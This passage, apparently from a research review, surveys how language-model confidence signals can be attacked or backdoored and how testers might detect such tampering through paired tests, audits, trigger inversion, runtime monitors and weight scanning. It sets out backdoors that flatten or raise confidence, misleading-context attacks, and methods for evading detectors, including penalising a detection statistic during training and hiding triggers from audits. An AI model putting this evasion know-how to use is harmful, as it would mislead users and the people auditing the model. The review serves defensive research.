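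Processing the pictures offered little protection. Saving them as heavily compressed JPEGs left attackers with 38% to 76% of their original scope to manipulate the question-end probe, and changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers. Randomised smoothing, which averages the score over several noisy copies of the picture, seemed to work until the researchers designed an attack that accounted for the noise. That attack lowered AUROC to between 0.10 and 0.20 in the combinations they tested.

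All of this concerns images, whose pixels an attacker can adjust by tiny amounts. Text can't be adjusted as finely, because changing even one word is a large step. An attacker might therefore find it much harder to use this method to change a text model's confidence without changing its answer.

### Confidence stated in words

Stated confidence is available even from models that don't reveal their probabilities, which makes it convenient for developers and attackers alike. Obadinma and Zhu, in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They edited a question, asked it again, and looked for a version that lowered the model's stated confidence. The averages below cover both models, three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence:

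| Edits to the question | Questions with lower confidence | Average drop on those questions | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen synonyms | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random substitutions, swaps and deletions | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |

These attacks don't preserve the answer, so an accuracy test on the edited questions would reveal them. The random edits affected more questions than the carefully chosen ones, which suggests that stated confidence is unstable. The method also allows several attempts and counts any drop in confidence, however small, as a success. One of the four ways of asking averages several sampled answers, and some of the successes counted there are probably chance variation.

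The way a developer asks for confidence strongly affects how easily an attack can lower it. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a percentage on one set of questions, replacing words with synonyms lowered its confidence on 3.5% of them, and the average fell only from 94.7% to 94.4%. When it also rated each step of its reasoning, synonyms lowered its confidence on 44.5% of the questions, and the average fell from 69.5% to 62.4%. The first method is more stable, but its average is so close to 100% that the score has little room to separate good answers from bad ones. Stated confidence also separated them poorly in the image study. For Gemma on one benchmark, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 before any attack, compared with about 0.80 for the probes.

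Obadinma and Zhu could also lower confidence without changing the question, by adding a string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Someone who gained access to those instructions could affect every later user. The models they tested are old, and in the main experiments they tried only to lower confidence, so their results are little help in judging whether an attacker could make a current model overstate its confidence.

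I found no test of a backdoor that changes a model's stated confidence. Such a backdoor is probably feasible, because fine-tuning easily teaches a model to write chosen text, and because Miao and Ungar moved the stated confidence of two models by tens of points through steering.

### Misleading context

Many systems give a model retrieved documents along with the question, and anyone who can alter those documents can mislead the model without access to it or its scores. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models received questions they had previously answered correctly, along with a false passage supporting a particular wrong answer. They chose that answer 75.38% of the time. A true passage that didn't apply to the question misled them 29.26% of the time, though the average falls to 20.55% without OLMo-2-13B.

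A confidence gate would help if the model became less confident when misled, but the evidence conflicts on whether it does. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to be plausible but wrong. Three open models then gave wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their uncertainty stayed low. In one example, after reading that an invented person had won the 2024 US presidential election, Qwen2.5-7B named that person as president, with higher logits than for its original answer.

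The uncertainty measure in that comparison is biased toward low values because it averages only the tokens about which the model was most certain. It also depends on the size of the raw logits, which can all rise together without changing any probability. Still, *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (2024), an earlier study of models that read images, found something similar with ordinary confidence values. When misleading instructions led GLM-4V to choose wrong options, its confidence in most of them was above 85%.

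*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) reports the opposite. Wrong answers caused by an attack had higher entropy and lower token probability than answers that stayed correct, and the difference was large enough that it might help detect successful attacks. The kind of falsehood may explain the disagreement. A coherent passage gives the model a reason to be confident in the wrong answer, whereas a prompt that merely pushes it towards that answer may leave it uncertain, because the prompt conflicts with what it learned in training. No study seems to have compared the two kinds directly.

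Misleading context changes the answer, so it isn't an answer-preserving attack. It matters here because a gate can let the wrong answer through even when nobody has tampered with the confidence score. Probes may help somewhat, since Zhou and colleagues found that they detected unreliable answers better than direct measures of uncertainty did, including under misleading context.

### Agreement between samples

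Agreement among several sampled answers depends on token probability, so it isn't an independent signal. When the answer is a single letter, agreement follows that letter's probability. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor should therefore lower agreement too, although they didn't measure this, and a backdoor that raised confidence should increase agreement.

With longer answers, the connection is looser, because a model can reach the same conclusion by different routes. The study of seven signals didn't attack sampling-based ones, but Liu and colleagues did. Their border nearly halved the agreement between responses, to 0.24 in one model. The lowest value their formula allows is 0.20. They didn't require the answers to stay the same, so we don't know whether an attacker could change agreement in longer answers while preserving the most common answer.

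Switching to another signal that needs only the model's text may not help much either. Biéchy and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on multiple-choice questions. They compared three methods, which were repeating the same question, rephrasing it each time, and asking the model for its confidence. Neither rephrasing nor asking was reliably better than plain repetition, and the stronger of the two reduced ECE by only 3.1% on average. Since these models vary so little between samples, high agreement can be weak evidence that an answer is right, even without an attacker.

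### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal prediction set is built from a confidence score, so a backdoor that manipulates the score can also manipulate the set. A backdoor that flattens the probabilities can fill the set with every option, as in the kidney example. One that raised a wrong answer's probability to 0.99 would leave only that answer in the set, making the model look certain. The 90% coverage guarantee doesn't extend to questions with the trigger, because the questions used to set the cutoff contained no trigger. Even methods that certify coverage against small changes to the input don't certify that right answers will rank above wrong ones.

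### The signals compared

The second column covers planted backdoors, which require an attacker who can change the model's weights. The next two columns cover attacks made through the input.

| Signal | Planted backdoor | Attack through the input | Access needed for the input attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy | Entropy rose on nearly all triggered multiple-choice questions in most tests; no test found on free text | AUROC fell to 0.06 or less on images with answers fixed | Model's weights | Weakest choice, with evidence from both routes |
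| Probe on activations | No test found | Standard probes fell to about 0.10 or less on short answers; two of four models resisted on long ones | Model's weights | Often more informative than token probability, but not safer |
| Separate verifier | No test found; should be unaffected if it comes from another source | AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.571 with no access to the verifier, and to 0.287 with full access | Answering model's weights; the verifier's scores or weights for serious damage | Best option if it is accurate and attackers can't query it |
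| Stated confidence | No test found | Fell on 29% to 43% of questions, but answers often changed too | Repeated queries | Unstable even under random edits |
| Agreement between samples | Should follow token probability for one-token answers; not measured | Fell sharply on images, with answers free to change | Logits of the model or a related one | Not independent of token probability; untested with answers fixed |
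| Conformal prediction set | Changes with the token probabilities | No test found with answers fixed | Depends on the underlying score | No safer than the score it uses |

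## Testing a model for manipulated confidence

A tester can check any confidence signal by running the model on cases with known answers and comparing its confidence scores with how often it is right. This can expose a confidence backdoor only if some of the cases contain the trigger, and even then a summary of the results can hide it.

### Preparing the cases

The tester starts by fixing the model version, the prompt, the chat format and the decoding, so that only the case itself can change the score. The prompt alone can make a large difference. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. A tester who compared results under one prompt with records from another could easily mistake the difference for tampering.

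The test should use the same settings as the real system. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, also recommends this. Some services don't let testers control every setting. For example, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) couldn't set the temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. In such cases, running some test cases twice shows how much the score varies by itself.

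Keeping the settings fixed prevents false alarms but doesn't reveal tampering. It can even hide a trigger that depends on a prompt format the tester left out, so the tester should later repeat the test in every format the system uses.

The cases should be a random sample from the real task and include both those whose answers the gate accepts and those whose answers it refers. They should keep their headers, signatures and formatting, which a public benchmark would lack, because any of these could contain a trigger.

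Grading errors can make a model look tampered with when it isn't. Meyer and colleagues had a program mark two models' answers to 100 trivia questions, then read all 26 answers it had marked wrong. Seven were right, and two more answered a question whose correct answer is disputed. Marking a right answer wrong makes a justifiably confident model look overconfident, and marking a wrong answer right makes a properly unsure model look as if someone had suppressed its confidence.

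Finally, the tester records each answer and its score from the same run, since a score from a separate run may belong to a different answer. Saving the full input, its source and the probabilities of the other options lets the tester regroup the cases later without running the model again.

### Why one overall figure hides the problem

Suppose ten of 1,000 test cases contain the trigger. The model gets 90% of these right, as usual, but gives them a confidence of 0.25, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.65. Since the ten cases are 1% of the test set, they add at most 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065 to ECE. They add less if the model is overconfident on other cases in the same confidence bin, because the two errors partly cancel.

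Chance alone has a larger effect. With 1,000 cases in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a measured ECE of 0.02 to 0.03. If the test set contains no triggered cases, the backdoor does not add to this error.

AUROC has the same weakness. If 1% of the right answers drop to the bottom of the ranking, AUROC falls by at most 0.01. Both figures are still worth calculating because they measure different faults.

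A confidence score can do well on both ECE and AUROC and still have a serious fault. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which every answer to a question got the same confidence, based only on how hard the question was. ECE was 0.01 and AUROC was 0.83, although the score couldn't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Overall metrics such as ECE can reveal a confidence score that is generally poor or a trigger that is common. If 20% of the cases contained the trigger from the example, those cases could add 0.13 to ECE.

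### Confidence bins and groups of cases

Looking at each bin separately helps a great deal if the attack lowers confidence, but much less if the attack raises it. The table compares the two kinds of attack, again with ten triggered cases in 1,000 and a gap of 0.65, on the assumption that the other cases in each bin are perfectly calibrated.

| Attack | Confidence | Accuracy | Other cases in the bin | Error within the bin | Added to ECE |
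|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers confidence | 0.25 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.0065 |
| Raises confidence | 0.95 | 0.30 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.0065 |

In the first row, 14 of the 30 answers in the bin are right, though the model's confidence implies only seven or eight. A count that high would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. In the second row, the ten triggered cases share a bin with 600 ordinary ones, and the error almost disappears.

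Grouping cases by where they came from can reveal both attacks. If the ten triggered cases from the first row formed their own group, nine of the ten answers would be right at an average confidence of 25%. The probability of this by chance is about 3 in 100,000. The result in the second row would be even less likely.

The most useful groups are based on how a trigger could get into the input. The tester can sort cases by sender, document type, language, writing style, subject and the organisations they mention, and compare results between prompt formats. The comparison will miss a trigger that doesn't match any of these groups.

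Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 100 groups and an untampered model, about five will fall outside a 95% range by chance, so the tester should check any suspicious group again with new cases. Even a gap that persists doesn't prove tampering, since an untampered model can be badly calibrated on an unusual group.

### Changing the wording but not the question

In a paired test, the tester rewords a question, changes its format or removes the text around it, then looks for cases where the model gives both versions the same answer but with very different confidence. The test doesn't need labels, so the tester can use thousands of real inputs that nobody has reviewed. If the writing style of an email sets off a backdoor, a plain rewrite should remove the trigger and return the confidence to normal.

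To recognise an unusual change, the tester needs to know how much confidence normally varies. Xia and colleagues gave 11 models the same questions with ten versions of the instructions and compared the confidence scores of equivalent answers. On two sets of questions, the standard deviation of the answer's token probability averaged 0.05 to 0.06. It averaged 0.01 to 0.02 for stated confidence and 0.08 to 0.11 for a probe applied to the end of the answer.

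A drop from 0.90 to 0.20 would be obvious against this background, but a drop from 0.83 to 0.77 would fail a gate with a threshold of 0.80 without being obvious. Such small changes are common even without an attack. When Meyer and colleagues asked two models again how likely their answers were to be right, using equivalent prompts, the ratings for 4.0% to 9.1% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The size of a change is therefore a better warning sign than whether it crosses the threshold.

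Rewording a question often changes the answer too. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), 18.5% of models' most confident correct answers became wrong when the question was reworded, as did 38.1% of their least confident correct answers. Confidence comparisons should therefore use only pairs in which the answer stays the same. The tester should count the other pairs separately, because a backdoor may also change some answers, as the text trigger seems to have done in Mistral-7B.

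Zeng and colleagues measured their attack success rate with a paired test, but they already knew the trigger. No published study seems to have checked whether a paired test can find a confidence backdoor when the tester doesn't know the trigger.

The method should work on real inputs if rewording removes the trigger. It wouldn't work if the trigger were the subject matter, which survives any rewording that keeps the meaning. It would also find little on clean test questions, because rewording them would rarely add the trigger by chance. However, an ordinary format test might accidentally set off one of Zeng and colleagues' syntax triggers, which was a small change to the words that ask for the answer.

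### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

If a supplier fine-tuned an open model, the tester can run the original and the fine-tuned version on the same inputs. Inputs that get the same answer from both models but with very different confidence deserve a closer look, especially if they have something in common. The average difference in confidence is much less informative, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes confidence. The tester can also fine-tune the original on clean data to provide a useful control.

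Zeng and colleagues also counted how often the attacked model produced a larger conformal prediction set than the original, again with the trigger present.

The best evidence that such a comparison can work without the trigger comes from Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*. Bulut planted a backdoor in a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, that made its code send web requests to the wrong address. A script ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. A language model then read each list and decided whether the fine-tuned model was suspicious:

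| Kind of fine-tuning | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| LoRA adapter | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The backdoor affected the probabilities even without the trigger. In 45 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models, the substituted part of the address was at the top of the list.

A confidence backdoor might be harder to spot this way. The redirect made one out-of-place word more likely, but a flattened distribution makes every wrong option a little more likely, so a reader sees nothing strange. Bulut didn't test a confidence backdoor, or an attacker who knew about the comparison and tried to evade it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares the weights instead, to search for the backdoor itself.

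### Confidential Guardian

All these tests assume that the tester can run the real model. A lender that keeps its model secret could answer an auditor's questions with a clean model or make up the scores. Rabanser and colleagues designed an audit called Confidential Guardian to prevent this. It is meant to detect Mirage, the attack in which an operator makes the model look uncertain about chosen people.

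The audit relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known answers, and the audit then has four steps:

1. The lender commits to a model, which means that it locks in the weights without revealing them.
2. For every reference case, the lender proves that the committed model produced the reported probabilities.
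3. The lender sorts the cases into bins by confidence and proves that it has correctly added up the confidence and the number of right answers in each bin.
4. The lender proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a public limit, α. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The second step isn't enough by itself, because Mirage is built into the weights and the manipulated scores do come from the model. Proving that the lender trained the model honestly would be more direct, but Rabanser and colleagues consider this infeasible for all but simple models. The audit also covers only the committed model. To show that applicants get the same model, the lender would have to tie its real decisions to the same commitment.

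Rabanser and colleagues tested the approach on the five classifiers they had attacked:

| Task | ECE before | ECE after | Error in the targeted bin | Proof time per case, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.033 |
| Image classification | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 |
| Age estimation | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 |
| Loan repayment | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 |
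| Income prediction | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 |

Choosing a limit is difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an ECE of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03. If the limit on overall ECE were 0.03, the three models in the top rows would fail before anyone had tampered with them, and the two in the bottom rows would pass after the attack. The errors in the targeted bins are all well above 0.03, which is a good reason to check every bin. But a model that no one has tampered with can also exceed the limit in a bin that contains few cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation.

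### Why the increase in ECE is misleading

The increases in ECE make the attack look easier to detect than it may be. A region's direct contribution to ECE is roughly its share of the test set multiplied by the gap between its accuracy and its target confidence:

| Task | Region's share | Gap in the region | Share × gap | Actual increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 5.31% | 0.57 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
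| Image classification | 1.00% | 0.73 | 0.007 | 0.116 |
| Age estimation | 22.92% | 0.40 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Loan repayment | 2.16% | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Income prediction | 8.39% | 0.21 | 0.018 | 0.013 |

For image classification, ECE rose by about 16 times what the region could explain. Most of the increase probably came from images outside the region, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain why. An attacker who avoided this side effect would raise ECE only from 0.066 to about 0.073, and the auditor would have to rely on the targeted bin.

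A weaker attack is also harder to detect. Raising the target confidence for the chosen loan applicants from 0.60 to 0.75 reduced the error in the targeted bin from 0.114 to 0.073. But a gate with a threshold of 0.80 would still refer these applicants.

Calibration can also look acceptable because accuracy has fallen along with confidence. When the training target gave the correct option no more probability than the alternatives, accuracy on the chosen loan applicants fell to little better than guessing, but the calibration error in the targeted bin was 0.025. An auditor who checked accuracy by group would notice the drop immediately.

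### What the proof costs

Rabanser and colleagues ran the proofs for the three smaller models on a laptop and estimated the resources needed for the two image models. The length of a full audit is the time per case multiplied by the number of cases in the reference set. An audit would take 14 seconds for the synthetic points, about an hour for loan repayment, two hours for income prediction and 18 days for age estimation. For age estimation, the lender and auditor would also exchange about 6 terabytes of data.

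The age estimator is a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is nearly 300 times as large, so auditing one at these speeds would be impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite a proof system designed for language models, but they didn't test it or apply any part of the audit to a language model.

### Why a secret trigger defeats the audit

The reference set must contain enough of the cases the attack affects. In the loan test, the region covered about 194 of the 9,000 cases. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of a region's cases from the reference set, the attack became harder to detect. With all of them removed, the models still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the attack also affected similar cases.

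An auditor can deal with this by collecting a large, representative sample. Young applicants with low credit scores exist whether or not the lender targets them, so the sample will include some. It is safer for the auditor to collect the data, since the lender could leave those people out.

A secret trigger is different because the attacker can keep it out of every input until after the audit. No representative sample would then contain it, and ordinary inputs might be too unlike the triggered ones to show even slight underconfidence. The supplier could therefore give a valid proof that a backdoored model is well calibrated on the reference set.

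Sampling live traffic can help once an attack has begun, but only if the trigger is fairly common. If the trigger appears in 1% of inputs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input. If it appears in 0.1%, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance, and one odd score among 3,000 wouldn't look suspicious.

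## Searching for a hidden trigger in the model

A tester who has the model but not the trigger can try to recover the trigger from the model. Researchers have built several kinds of tools for this, almost all for backdoors that change what a model answers or writes. Nobody appears to have tested the detectors described here on a confidence backdoor, so their ability to find one can only be inferred from what each is designed to detect.

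### Looking for an input that forces a different answer

Trigger inversion searches for one small change that makes a model give the same chosen answer to almost any input. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes a general version for image classifiers. The tester needs the model and a small set of clean, correctly labeled images. For each label, the search adjusts a pattern, the area it covers and the way it is added to the image until the model assigns that label to the altered images. Limits on the size and visibility of the change prevent the search from replacing the whole image. Across nine models and eight kinds of attack, the patterns it found produced the chosen label 95.6% of the time on average.

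UNICORN defines the attacker's label as different from the model's label for the clean input. A confidence backdoor never meets that definition because it leaves the answer unchanged. In a search for a trigger that forces answer D on the kidney question, the real trigger raises D's probability from 0.02 to 0.16, but it counts as a failure because the answer is still A.

Flattening might still be detectable indirectly. With the trigger present, option A leads by only 0.22 logits, so a slight extra push toward any other option would change the answer. A search could therefore find the trigger combined with such a push. But Neural Cleanse, which most later methods build on, looks for one label that is much easier to force than the rest, and a flattening backdoor makes all of them about equally easy. A backdoor that raised confidence would make the answer harder to change, which would steer the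 search away from the trigger.

The search could be restated for confidence. Let $M$ be the suspect model, $R$ the trusted original, $H$ the entropy over the options, $x$ a clean question and $t$ a candidate trigger. The tester would look for a $t$ that leaves nearly all answers unchanged and gives a large average value of

$$S(t) = \big[H_M(x+t) - H_M(x)\big] - \big[H_R(x+t) - H_R(x)\big]$$

The bracket for $M$ measures how much the candidate raises the suspect's entropy. Subtracting the bracket for $R$ removes the effect that the same words have on a model without the backdoor. If a candidate raised entropy from 0.52 to 1.79 in the suspect and from 0.49 to 0.60 in the original, its score would be 1.16. A strongly negative score on questions where the model is normally unsure would point to a backdoor that raises confidence.

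*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares two models with and without the trigger in the same way, but measures how much higher the attacker's label scores than the original one. Replacing that difference with entropy gives the formula above. UNICORN also relies on the observation that once a model recognises a trigger, the rest of the image no longer affects the label. With a confidence backdoor, the trigger should make the entropy nearly independent of the question, even though the answer still depends on it. A search adapted to confidence backdoors could use that instead.

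Text makes any such search harder, because the tester can't adjust words gradually as they can pixels. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers in a language model, roughly the same as random sentences. Other searches have done better when they could aim for a known, fixed reply. A search for raised entropy has no such target, and it would have to try complete rewrites of a prompt to find a syntax or style trigger.

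### Watching for runs of high confidence

A monitor can also check the model's output during use. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that an ordinary backdoor teaches a model one fixed text. If 10% of 10,000 training examples share that text, the model trains on it 3,000 times in three passes over the data, compared with three times for each clean example. The model then writes the text with almost complete certainty throughout, whereas its confidence in normal text drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

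ConfGuard counts consecutive steps at which the top token has a probability above 0.99. When the count reaches ten, ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model. It needs only the top probability at each step, and it added 0.02 seconds to a response that took 5.42 seconds without it.

The test used five triggers, including rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles. In the main experiment, each trigger made the model write a command that downloads and runs a program. These are the averages over the five triggers, in per cent:

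| Model | Data set | Triggered outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social reasoning | 99.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 99.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common-sense questions | 97.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Social reasoning | 99.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | 98.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common-sense questions | 94.1 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Social reasoning | 99.8 | 9.4 |
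| DeepSeek-7B | Chat | 99.7 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Common-sense questions | 97.7 | 8.7 |

The detection rates are excellent, but the false alarms would be a problem when triggers are rare. If ten of 10,000 chats with the Llama model contained the trigger, ConfGuard would flag those ten and more than 500 clean ones.

ConfGuard can't detect a backdoor that lowers confidence on one answer token. Such a backdoor has no fixed text to repeat, it affects one token when the rule needs ten, and a top probability of 0.20 resets the counter. Raising the confidence of a single option letter to 0.999 wouldn't set off the rule either. ConfGuard might catch a backdoor that raised confidence throughout a long answer, although some models are that confident without a backdoor. ConfGuard's designers suspect that Qwen had an 18.6% false-alarm rate because it had already trained on similar questions.

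Reversing the rule to flag low confidence would add little, since a confidence gate already does that and low confidence alone doesn't distinguish a triggered question from a hard one. The distribution of probability across the options might be more informative. Genuine uncertainty is usually split between two or three options, whereas the training target of Zeng and colleagues makes all the wrong options equally likely. A monitor could look for unusually even probabilities among the wrong options. This check is untested, and an attacker could evade it by choosing a less even target.

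### Backdoors that hide behind low confidence

The assumption that backdoors are overconfident predates ConfGuard, as does the way around it. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) built a detector for image classifiers on the premise that an effective backdoor needs high confidence on the poisoned training examples. In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) designed image backdoors that avoid this high confidence. They gave the attacker's label to only some of the poisoned images and left the true label on the others, so the model learned to give the attacker's label only a slightly higher probability than the true one.

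Loosening the link between trigger and label weakens three well-known defences. STRIP alters an input repeatedly and flags it if the predictions stay unusually certain, which they no longer do. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that strongly forces one label, but the trigger now favours its label only weakly. Fine-Pruning relies on the trigger producing abnormally large activations, which a weak preference is less likely to create. Peng and colleagues report that their backdoors were much harder to detect with STRIP and Neural Cleanse than ordinary versions, and succeeded about as often or more often.

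In image classifiers, inconsistent labels alone were enough to hold confidence near a chosen level when the trigger was present. These backdoors also change the answer, so they aren't confidence backdoors. They make it more plausible that someone who can only poison data could plant a confidence backdoor in a language model, but they don't show that the model's answers would stay the same.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

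A detector that examines the weights doesn't depend on what the backdoor does to the output. Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted original, without running the suspect model, to find the token whose processing the fine-tuning changed most.

For each weight matrix it scans, the method computes the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect and a reference. It also measures $x_l(k)$, the vector that usually represents token $k$ at the input to layer $l$, by running the original model on five neutral sentence openings. The size of $\Delta W\,x_l(k)$ shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Averaging this size over the matrices at one place in the network gives a raw score, $\sigma_l(k)$.

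The raw scores are nearly useless because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. Between two unrelated clean versions, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

The method keeps each token's highest $z$ over the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

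Khilar fixed the method in writing before the main test. The backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. The table shows how often the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, including when the attacker tried to evade the scan:

| What the attacker does | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
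| Also retrains those layers on clean data | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Leaves 13 layers unchanged, then disguises them | 0 of 16 | not run |
| Penalises the statistic during training | 0 of 8 | not run |

The last row shows the most serious weakness. An attacker who knew the statistic could suppress it without losing attack success or accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual place in each of those eight models, so a list of candidates might recover it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

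Even the 14 successes in the top row are less conclusive than they look, because they come from only six trigger phrases. Even if every run were independent, 14 out of 14 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%. In a related test only for whether a backdoor was present, an adjusted version of the method flagged none of six clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

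The results may also not hold for larger models. The models in the main test had at most 0.5 billion parameters, whereas the smallest that Zeng and colleagues attacked had about 7 billion. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The training methods differ too, since Khilar tested full fine-tuning on one artificial task, with the token embeddings held fixed, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained LoRA adapters.

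The statistic doesn't require the answer to change, so it could plausibly find a text trigger that alters only confidence. The other triggers that Zeng and colleagues used would be harder to find. Their syntax trigger consists of very common words, which the method handles least well, and their style trigger has no single token to identify. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input rather than on any word in it.

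### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor. The scanner prompts a model with the special markers from the model's chat format, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. It then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model.

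One sign of a backdoor is that the model's attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the entropy of the model's output collapses, because the trigger leads to one fixed reply. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

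A confidence backdoor would weaken several of these signs. Flattening the output distribution raises entropy, so a scanner that scores candidates by how much they lower entropy would rank the real trigger too low. It would need to score large changes in either direction. Leaked training data could still reveal a text trigger, but the training that Zeng and colleagues describe appears to have scored only the answer options, so the model may not have memorised a trigger it never had to generate. The attention pattern is harder to predict because the model must still use the question to keep its answer.

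Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined the scanner's reliance on memorisation, using a backdoor that responds to a subject and a tone instead of a phrase. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. The sampling was simpler than the scanner's own, which tries 510 decoding settings, so the result suggests that the scanner may miss triggers without a fixed phrase but doesn't measure how often it fails.

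### Finding the parts of the model that carry the backdoor

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues examined a model's activations to find out how a backdoor operates. They trained a probe to recognise backdoor features in the activations, then identified which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) process these features. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. Adding a single vector to the activations at one point in the model could switch the backdoor on for clean inputs or off for triggered ones.

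The score for each head measures how disabling that head affects the attacker's target label, as *SafeSeek* (2026) explains, so it is designed for backdoors that change the answer. For a confidence backdoor, a researcher could instead measure the effect on entropy, counting only questions whose answer stays the same. If a few heads carried the backdoor, disabling them should return confidence to normal on triggered questions and barely change it on clean ones.

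This approach seems to need examples with the trigger, so it would be more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one. A component that responds to the trigger may also not control the backdoor's behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that switches a model's output to French and found that a late-layer feature can look important because it helps produce the French text, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. Similarly, Khilar found that restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the traces in the weights that reveal a trigger need not be what makes it work.

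### What a test on a confidence backdoor would need

A researcher could test the weight-reading method and Microsoft's scanner on confidence backdoors without inventing a new attack. The test would need models with known backdoors, some that lower confidence and some that raise it, with text, syntax and style triggers. It would also need clean models fine-tuned on the same questions, including some legitimately recalibrated to be less confident, to check whether the detectors mistake any change in confidence for a backdoor.

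A third group of models should have an ordinary backdoor with the same triggers and the same amount of training. If a scanner found the triggers in these models but missed them in the models with confidence backdoors, the likely reason would be that the confidence backdoors don't change the answers. If it missed the triggers in both groups, the trigger or the model's size would be a better explanation. The person running the scanner shouldn't know which models are clean, and the results should list missed triggers and false alarms separately for each kind of trigger.

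### What theory rules out

Whether a backdoor can stay hidden from any practical test depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that when an attacker works only through the labels of training data, a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn to recognise triggered inputs. Training a model to react to a trigger teaches it a rule that separates these inputs from clean ones, and the defender can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

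Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a style trigger, the backdoored models separated triggered from clean inputs with a balanced accuracy of 79%, and the defender's models with 80%. With a syntax trigger, the figures were 86% and 84%. When the trigger followed a secret rule that is hard to learn, both groups of models scored about 50%, which is chance.

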